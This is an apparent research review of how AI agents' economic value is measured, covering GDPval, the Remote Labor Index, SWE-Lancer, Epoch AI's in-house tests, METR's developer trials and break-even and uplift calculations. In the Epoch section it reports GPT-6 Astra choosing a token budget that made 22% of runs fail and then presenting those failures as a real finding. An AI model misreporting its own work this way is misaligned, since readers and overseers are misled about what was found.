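Models passed that mark within months. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so it was ahead of the professionals even if ties are counted as losses.

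The judgments behind these scores are noisy. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and hiding the labels did not fully conceal who had done the work, since Grok's work sometimes identified it by name. Appearance also affected the scores. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to check its layouts, the squares disappeared and its score rose by five percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so an employer who mainly needs correct figures might have been better off with GPT-5, despite its lower score.

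A model's work can lose to a professional's and still be good enough to use. OpenAI asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost. They judged about 29% of it unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, and about 48% acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They thought the other 23% was better than the professional's. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 18% of all its work was unusable.

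Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) dispute the choice of occupations in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They argue that fields should not be selected by their share of the economy, because AI's effects will be concentrated in a few of them. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. That is a sensible choice for tracking the most advanced models, but GDPval is more useful to people who work in a field like real estate.

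### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, built the measure on which GPT-5 scored 1.7%. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 complete projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The freelancers supplied the brief, the input files and their finished work, and reported how long each project took and what it cost. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633. The medians were lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few large projects raise the averages.

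Trained evaluators and subject experts compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. They decide whether it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three people judge each project, and the majority decides.

automation rate = projects where a reasonable client would accept the AI's work / all projects

Manus, the best agent in the first results, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

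The index also adds up the prices of the projects an agent completes, though no client paid for the agent's work. Manus's total was $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. This is about half its automation rate, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Because nearly all the work failed, this is weak evidence that they judged carefully. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. Evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each project, which is long enough to spot an obvious fault such as an eight-second video, but judging will get harder as agents' mistakes become less obvious. The researchers expected agreement to fall as the work improved.

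### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best score rose more than sixfold in under eight months. The Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 post *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an automation rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The last column of the table shows a 95% margin of error due to chance in which projects were chosen. It was calculated for this report from the number of projects because Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, doesn't give one.

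| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 | 1% to 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 | 2% to 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4% to 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5% to 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12% to 21% |

The five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance. Fable 5's lead is more convincing. The Center first reported Fable 5's score as 16.1%, based on 218 projects, because US export controls interrupted the evaluation. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, explains that the score would still have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

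Better models explain only part of the rise, because the Center also gave the newer ones a much better set-up. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little useful software. The three newest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent also inspected their work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center set a spending limit of $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text. Because the set-ups differed, the table doesn't show how much of the rise came from the models themselves. Employers can use the better set-up too, so the newer figures are more relevant.

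The Center also tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until its scores for older models matched the human average of about 3%, then had it judge two newer models. The agent scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 6.25% and 8.33% from human judges, but it still ranked the models correctly.

One project shows how such errors can happen. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen model and an attractive picture made with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in the right software and inspect it, which current agents do poorly. A client in a hurry might also miss the problem.

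The index also reports autoflation, the percentage fall in the total cost of the projects if clients use AI wherever its work is acceptable and cheaper. This leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose an agent tries two $200 jobs at $50 each and completes one. Autoflation includes $50 for the completed job and $200 for a freelancer to do the other, a saving of 37.5%. But the client also paid $50 for the failed attempt, so the real saving is 25%, and less once the time spent checking the work is included.

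### Why GPT-5 scored 39% and 1.7%

The length of the work seems to explain the difference between GPT-5's two scores. GDPval's published tasks take a person about 6.7 hours on average, while the index's projects take 28.9 hours. If GPT-5 had the same chance of failing in every hour of human work, as on Ord's half-life curve, a success rate of 39% at 6.7 hours would fall to 0.39^(28.9/6.7), or 1.7%, at 28.9 hours.

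The exact match is a coincidence. When the Center grouped the index's projects by how long they had taken people, success rates rose slightly with length. Agents don't do well even on the index's short projects, so length isn't the main obstacle. Brand and Burnham's review includes a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its tasks are the shortest of all, but its top score was well below GDPval's.

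| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | text and office documents | written answers | video, images, audio and 3D models |
| Information supplied | only what the task needs | many irrelevant files as well | only what the task needs |
| Judge | human experts | an AI model with a list of criteria | human evaluators |
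| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The type of output is a better explanation. Evaluators for the index inspect the work in a web viewer, so the index excludes projects that are hard to judge that way, such as back-end programming. This removed work that agents do well and left a large share of design, animation and audio. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Agents are generally weaker with images and sound than with text. Some of the programs that professionals use, including Photoshop, also do not run on the Linux computers the agents were given.

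Size still matters because a large project has more parts that must all be right. GDPval tasks usually call for a single file, while one of the index's public examples asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. An agent that gets only five of those six deliverables right fails the project.

The brief explains less of this gap, since both benchmarks supply everything the task requires, but it does affect scores. When OpenAI cut the task instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. APEX-Agents surrounds the relevant documents with files from unrelated projects, which may partly explain its low scores, although its makers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

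Rules about ties cannot explain the gap either. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% of its GDPval comparisons outright, and counting ties added 21 points. Even without ties, its score was far above the 2.5% it got on the index at a lower setting. The index also gives credit for equal work, and is more lenient than GDPval in one respect. An agent's work can be a little less polished than the freelancer's and still pass if it satisfies the brief and a client would accept it. On GDPval, the agent loses the comparison if an expert slightly prefers the professional's version.

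The poor set-up probably lowered the index's first scores, but not by enough to explain the gap. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and better software than the first agents and still scored only 3.75%.

### Freelance jobs scored in dollars

A project's price might predict whether an agent can do it, even if the hours it took don't. Researchers can check this for software with OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from early 2025. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey of AI benchmarks, describes it as a collection of more than 1,400 freelance jobs from Upwork with total payouts of over $1 million. The jobs range from small bug fixes to new features worth up to $32,000.

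In the programming jobs, the agent writes the code and automated tests decide whether it works. Experienced engineers verified each test three times. In the management jobs, the agent reads several proposals for solving a problem and picks one, and it succeeds if it picks the same one as the manager who originally did the hiring. An agent "earns" the price of each job it completes:

dollars earned = sum of the prices of the jobs the agent completes

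Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26.2% of the programming jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs, earning about $403,000 across both, roughly 40% of the total available. This combined figure overstates how much programming the agent could take over, because the management jobs involved choosing among finished proposals. That is easier than writing one, and an agent that picked at random would get some right.

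OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it, even though scoring in dollars is meant to give more credit for harder work. METR's January note calls the lack of correlation surprising, because price should be a reasonable proxy for an engineer's hours, and its author could not explain it.

Prices may depend on things other than how hard a task is for an AI. A client may pay extra to fix a fault that is costing sales, even if the repair is simple, or pay little for a fault that turns out to be hard to find. Much of the price of a large feature may also cover routine code, which takes a person many hours and a model a few minutes. Similarly, in the index, models finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they cannot transcribe music that a skilled professional transcribes quickly. Nobody has tested these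 possible explanations on SWE-Lancer.

If price is unrelated to success, the share of the money an agent earns will on average equal the share of jobs it completes, but a few expensive jobs will make the dollar figure less stable. Suppose an agent completes half of 100 jobs, of which 99 pay $500 and one pays $32,000. It earns about 70% of the money if it completes the expensive job and about 30% if it doesn't. The pass rate is a better measure of the agent, though the dollar total is more vivid.

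SWE-Lancer uses real prices, but no client decides whether to accept the work. Its automated tests can pass code that the project's maintainers would refuse to merge.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested agents on work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 realistic tasks given to six models. Epoch marks the results against a list of what it would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means that it could hand the task over to the model.

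*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but the output for every task still had to be rejected or revised. The models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a cluttered chart where the human designer had made a simple one.

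In a small experiment on other AI models, Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. This mistake would have been more serious than a bad chart, because a reader who trusted the article would have learned something false, even if the rest of the work was good.

An agent can therefore score 65% without finishing any work. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it meets all ten about 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation shows why a steady rise in the average score could lead to a sudden rise in the number of tasks that Epoch can hand over.

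The newest leading models had not reached that point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees.

Epoch's result depends partly on which tasks it kept. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has now partly automated that step. If it keeps removing tasks once agents can do them, its verdict could stay at "not yet" while agents take over more of the work. The sample is also small, with eleven tasks from one research organisation, but the people setting the standard know what they need and would use the result.

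### Clients who change their minds, and expensive mistakes

Agents on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index get one set of instructions and submit one final product. Freelancers, however, routinely make changes after a client sees their work, such as moving the bathroom on a floor plan. The index excludes team projects and projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on conversations with colleagues or on a company's own software.

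This makes the tests easier in one way, because the agent never has to find out what the client really wants. It also makes them harder because, as in METR's study of maintainers, the agent gets no comments and no second attempt, while the freelancer's version may already include several rounds of corrections. The automation rate is therefore the share of projects an agent can complete without client feedback. The share it could complete with some feedback may be much higher.

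Both benchmarks count every failure the same, however serious, as METR's pass-or-fail scoring does. Experts called 3% of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm.

Even rare failures of this kind can do more damage than the work is worth. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons and 3% of those losses were catastrophic, about one task in 55 ended in a catastrophe. The average published task is worth about $400. If each catastrophe cost $40,000, the expected damage would be about $730 per task, and a reviewer would have to catch nearly half of the catastrophes to bring it down to $400. Professionals make dangerous mistakes too, but OpenAI did not have their work rated in the same way, so GDPval cannot show whether the agent or the person is riskier.

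## Time and money saved after checking and repair

A firm deciding whether to use an agent has to weigh the time the agent saves against the time needed to check its work and repair its mistakes. In the database script example, the job takes a programmer two hours by hand. The agent fails on half of its attempts, and the programmer then has to do the job anyway.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose the programmer throws away a bad script and starts again. The expected cost of delegating, in minutes of the programmer's time, is:

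cost of delegating = b + r + (1 − p)h

Here b is the time spent briefing the agent, r is the time spent reviewing its work, p is the agent's success rate and h is the time the task takes by hand. Delegating saves time if it costs less than h, which is true when the agent's success rate is above:

break-even success rate = (b + r) / h

If a task takes 120 minutes by hand, and briefing an agent takes 10 minutes and reviewing its work takes 15, an agent with a 50% success rate saves 35 minutes on average. The total is 10 + 15 + 60 = 85 minutes, where the 60 is the average time spent redoing failed tasks by hand. The break-even success rate is 25/120, or about 21%, so an agent that fails three times in four still saves an average of 5 minutes per task.

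An agent must succeed more often to save time on shorter tasks, unless briefing and review get shorter too. If a task takes 30 minutes by hand and still needs 25 minutes of briefing and review, the agent must succeed 83% of the time to break even. Briefing and review also limit how much time a perfect agent can save. They take 25 minutes on the two-hour script, so the programmer can be at most 4.8 times as fast.

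The formula assumes that a failed script is worthless. If the programmer can repair any bad script in 30 minutes, delegating takes at most 55 minutes of their time and is worthwhile at any success rate. But if they spend an hour trying to repair each bad script before giving up and rewriting it, each failure adds 180 minutes and the break-even success rate rises to 47%. Any interventions while the agent is working also take up the programmer's time.

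### Failures that slip past review

The programmer may also approve a script that doesn't work. Let m be the share of failures that review misses, and L the cost of each one:

cost of delegating = b + r + (1 − p)[(1 − m)h + mL]

break-even success rate = 1 − (h − b − r) / [(1 − m)h + mL]

If review misses 10% of failures and each of these takes 1,200 minutes (20 hours) to fix, the average failure takes 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 1,200 = 228 minutes to fix. With a 50% success rate, delegating takes an average of 139 minutes, longer than writing the script by hand.

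| Cost of each missed failure | Average cost of a failure | Cost of delegating at 50% success | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures missed | 120 minutes | 85 minutes | 21% |
| 1,200 minutes | 228 minutes | 139 minutes | 58% |
| 24,000 minutes | 2,508 minutes | 1,279 minutes | 96% |

The success rate an agent needs therefore depends on how much time a missed error wastes. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is worth using if a missed error wastes 20 hours, but not if it wastes 400. METR considers a 98% success rate necessary for some tasks, which would be the break-even rate here if each missed error wasted about 770 hours.

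More careful review can make a weaker agent worth using. If a missed failure leads to 24,000 minutes of lost time, the break-even success rate drops from 96% to 82% when the programmer spends 45 minutes on review instead of 15 and misses only 1% of failures.

The comparison so far also assumes that the programmer's own scripts are perfect, which biases it against the agent. If 1% of them contain an unnoticed error that also wastes 24,000 minutes, writing a script by hand takes 360 minutes on average, including the time lost to errors. With the original 15-minute review, the break-even rate then falls from 96% to 88%.

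### The agent's running cost

The firm also pays for the agent. If the programmer costs $60 an hour, each dollar the agent costs is equivalent to one minute of the programmer's time, and the formula becomes:

break-even success rate = (b + r + c) / h

Here c is the running cost in minutes, and review catches every failure. At $5 per million tokens, an attempt that uses 2.5 million tokens costs $12.50, which raises the break-even rate from 21% to 31%. An attempt that uses 50 million tokens costs $250, more than the $120 the firm would pay the programmer for the whole job, so the agent would lose money even if every attempt succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute tested agents with both budgets and found much longer time horizons with the larger one. A budget that lengthens the time horizon can therefore reduce the saving on short tasks.

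*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) quotes a report that one Meta employee used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost more than $1.4 million at the same price.

The agent's running time matters only if somebody waits for it. If the agent takes 20 minutes and the programmer does nothing useful in that time, those minutes count against the time saved. The programmer can avoid sitting idle by giving another agent a task, but then has more work to supervise.

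### GDPval's estimate of the savings

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar calculation for GDPval, in which experts compare AI models' office work with a professional's. They assumed that a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. They counted the model's running time and cost, but not the time needed to write the instructions. On average, a task took a professional 404 minutes, worth $361 in wages, and a review took 109 minutes, worth $86.

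| Model | Success rate | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up with review and redoing | Cost improvement with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.90 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.13 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.18 times |

GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as a professional if nobody checks its work, but only 12% faster after counting the time spent reviewing its work and redoing failed tasks. These figures imply that a model must succeed on about 28% of tasks to break even on time, which explains why o4-mini saves little time and using GPT-4o takes longer than having a professional do the work alone.

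The speed-up depends on what counts as success. If a professional redid only the roughly 18% of GPT-5's work that was unusable, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times. A model with the top score of February 2026, 74%, would give about 1.8 times if running it and reviewing its work took as long as they did for GPT-5. Even a perfect model would give only 3.6 times, because its work would still take time to review.

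Patwardhan and colleagues also considered retrying the model until it succeeds, which raises GPT-5's speed-up to 1.39 times. This assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 instead always succeeded at 39% of tasks and never at the others, trying twice before doing the task by hand would be slower than not using the model, at 0.94 times the professional's speed. But a professional could improve the instructions between attempts and get faster at reviewing, which would make retries more worthwhile than calculated.

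The researchers acknowledge leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. GPT-5 saves about $54 per task with one attempt. At a rate of one catastrophe in 55 tasks, that saving would disappear if reviewers missed a tenth of the catastrophes and each missed one cost $30,000. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend reviewing one another's work, which makes the model look worse than it should.

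### METR's 2025 trial

These calculations rely on guesses about how long briefing, review and repair take on real work. Researchers can avoid the guesses by timing whole tasks with and without AI, as METR did in a randomised trial in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

Sixteen developers listed tasks they needed to do on large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look better by splitting a job into several smaller ones. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI tools, and the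 models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but METR adjusted it because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Economists predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

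METR's screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI produced.

Developers who know a project well also have less time to save. With 25 minutes of briefing and review, the break-even success rate is 21% for someone who would take two hours by hand, but only 4% for a newcomer who would take ten. Becker and colleagues found some evidence for this, as the slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better.

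The researchers warned that the result might not apply to unfamiliar code or to later models. Models have improved so much since then that the 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers' mistaken belief that they had become faster is still relevant, because many later estimates of AI's benefits rely on workers' own reports.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that the ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The results are consistent with anything from a sizeable speed-up to a small slowdown.

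METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers kept some of the work where AI would have helped most out of the trial. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

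Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to two hours. Across all nine tasks, AI cuts the total from 36 hours to 16.4, a reduction of 54%. If the developer leaves out the long task, the measured reduction is only 10%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks METR assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Working on several tasks at once made the recorded times less accurate.

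The first trial probably had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The estimated 19% slowdown may therefore have been too pessimistic even for the tools of early 2025.

Better AI makes this kind of trial harder to run, because people become less willing to work without it. METR's November 2026 pilot, which found a 1.8-fold speed-up from Claude Fable 5 over Claude Opus 4.6, avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. To estimate Fable 5's speed-up over working without AI, a firm would have to multiply this figure by Opus 4.6's speed-up over working without AI, which the pilot did not measure.

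### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Logs of people's normal work offer a cheaper way to estimate the time saved, and nobody has to give up AI. In a February research note by Amy Deng, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used Claude Code in January:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

Deng measured the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute periods in which a person had typed at least one message. Each period counted once, even if the person was running several agents at the same time. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful work. It counted failed or abandoned work as zero.

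The factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may therefore save a lot of time that METR's trials missed, because developers in those trials worked on one task at a time. However, the extra tasks may also have been less useful.

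Deng treats these factors as rough upper limits on how much more productive people had become. On 34 transcripts that staff had also estimated, the model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of theirs, but mostly too high. The model sometimes counted a task as successful when the user had given up without complaining. It also estimated how long a generally experienced engineer would take, although staff often specialise in the tasks they do and would have been faster.

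The factor also covers only the part of the day when people use the agent. Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding with an agent and four hours in meetings, and the agent makes coding four times as fast. The coding would have taken 16 hours without AI, so the whole day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, which is an overall factor of 2.5.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It asked three models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the 41 main contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of the days they worked, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody could do that much unaided in one day, so this is good evidence that AI speeds up some of the coding. The size of the speedup is less certain, because for a typical change the highest of the three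 estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

### Why time saved exceeds the gain in output

People change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them quicker. In the transcripts that staff checked for Deng, about three and a half of eight code changes were work the person would not have done without AI. The time those changes would have taken by hand does not count as time saved, because nobody would have spent it.

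In a May note on this problem, METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks measures how much faster people complete the work they did before they had AI, while uplift on new tasks measures how much faster they complete the work they choose to do with it. Uplift in value measures how much more useful their output is. Under some simplifying assumptions:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

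METR gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code changes. Each document and each change takes an hour. AI then makes code changes twice as fast. The engineer still splits the day equally, and so produces four documents and eight changes.

The old work took eight hours without AI and would now take six with it, an uplift of 33%. The new work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value depends on how useful the extra code is. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 41%.

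The differences grow as AI gets better at some tasks than others. In METR's second example, a code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI.

| Kind of uplift | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| In value | 41% | 124% |
| On new tasks | 50% | 200% |

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) set out the mathematics in *Formal Uplift*. In their model, people have a fixed amount of time and choose the mix of tasks they value most. They do more of the tasks that AI has made faster, but each extra unit is usually worth less than the last. The inequality can fail if people misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in the 2025 trial did.

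METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in half an hour that would have taken ten hours by hand, a 20-fold speedup. If the dashboard is worth only one hour of the researcher's time, the real benefit is half an hour, not the nine and a half hours saved compared with building it by hand.

The same problem affects estimates for the whole economy. Anthropic's researchers estimated that its Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They based this on findings that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for a task by about 80%. METR thinks the result is probably too high because the 80% comes from requests that people chose to give Claude. Someone might translate a simple paragraph five times as fast with Claude, but a professional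 translator wouldn't necessarily do all their work five times as fast.

Workers report a larger gain in speed than in value. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could find public work by only two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

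### From more code to more finished work

Employers often count code instead of asking workers to estimate their gains, but code is only part of the work. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) used a standard economic model to estimate what this meant for researchers' total output:

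researcher uplift = M^β

Here M is the increase in code and β is the share of a researcher's time previously spent coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines as a person for the same task, the true increase in code is 4.4 times and the uplift is about 2.1. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

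METR later spent 11 weeks studying whether Anthropic was developing AI faster. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

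At other companies, the increase in accepted code has been smaller. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that Microsoft engineers who adopted coding agents in early 2026 merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that had told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with experience, and the company approached its target after ten months. Neither company assigned the tools at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

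The extra code also needs checking. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. Automatic tools soon reviewed more of the code than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck across 718 firms. When firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, so software output did not increase as much as coding did.

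A firm can shorten reviews by checking less carefully, but it risks missing more failures. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company later had to undo or fix. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports less reassuring figures for a larger group of 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Their individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains.

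## From tasks completed to labour replaced

To work out how much labour an agent replaces, a firm has to add up the time the agent saves on each task. The total depends on how much weight each task gets and on what happens to the work the agent can't do.

### Choosing the weights

The usual sum is a weighted average:

share of work automated = sum of (weight of each task × share of it that AI does) / sum of weights

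Suppose a firm employs ten clerks at $20 an hour and ten engineers at $80 an hour, all working 40 hours a week. An agent takes over data entry, which used to occupy each clerk for 20 hours a week.

| What the firm counts | Affected by the agent | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 200 of 800 | 25% |
| Wages | $4,000 of $40,000 | 10% |
| Workers who did the task | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Workers whose whole job the agent does | 0 of 20 | 0% |

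It would be correct to report either that AI affects half the firm's workers or that it does a tenth of the firm's work. Weighting by hours measures how much working time the agent frees, and weighting by wages measures what that time is worth. The number of workers affected is a poor measure of either.

Weights also go out of date. A year later the clerks spend no time on data entry, so a new survey of staff hours would give the task a weight of zero. The measured share of work automated would then fall to zero, even though the agent was still doing the same work. The firm can avoid this by keeping the weights from before it had the agent. Those weights leave out work people started doing only because AI made it quick, but that work doesn't replace anyone's labour.

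### The cost-share rule

Economists usually weight tasks by cost. In 1978 Charles Hulten showed that a small productivity gain in one part of an economy raises total productivity by the size of the gain times that part's share of output. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, applied the idea to tasks:

fall in total cost = sum of (each task's share of total cost × fall in the cost of that task)

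If tasks that make up 20% of a firm's costs become 30% cheaper, its total costs fall by 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%.

Acemoglu used the rule to estimate AI's effect on the US economy over ten years. About 20% of work, weighted by its value, was exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. AI would reduce the labour cost of those tasks by 27%. Labour is a little over half of their total cost, so the total would fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of only 0.66% over ten years.

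The multiplication is sound, but its inputs are old. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with early chatbots. If half of all work were exposed, firms could profitably automate half of that, and AI halved the labour cost, the same rule would give 6.7%, ten times as much. These inputs are probably the first thing to dispute in Acemoglu's forecast.

The rule works best for small changes. It also measures cost, so it doesn't show whether the firm saves its 6% by employing fewer people or by having the same people produce more.

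### The work that is left

The remaining work matters more as automation spreads. If AI does a share *a* of a job's working time and does it *s* times as fast as a person, the whole job speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of a job instantly, the other 20% still takes as long as before, so the whole job goes at most five times as fast. If AI does its share ten times as fast as a person, and somebody has to wait for it, the job goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI is instant but checking its work takes a tenth of the whole job's original time, the job goes 3.3 times as fast.

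Automating the first half of a job doubles its maximum speed. Going from 80% to 90% automated also doubles the maximum, from five times the original speed to ten. A job can therefore change slowly for years while AI takes over most of its tasks, then change quickly as the last few are automated.

Even after a fivefold speed-up, the number of people the firm needs depends on how much work customers want. If ten people did the work before, two can now produce the same amount. But the work has become cheaper, so customers may want more of it. If they want three times as much, the firm needs six people, and if they want five times as much, it needs all ten.

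In its September report, OpenAI predicted this pattern in its own research, with the least automatable tasks taking up a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the text its agents wrote.

### When every step has to work

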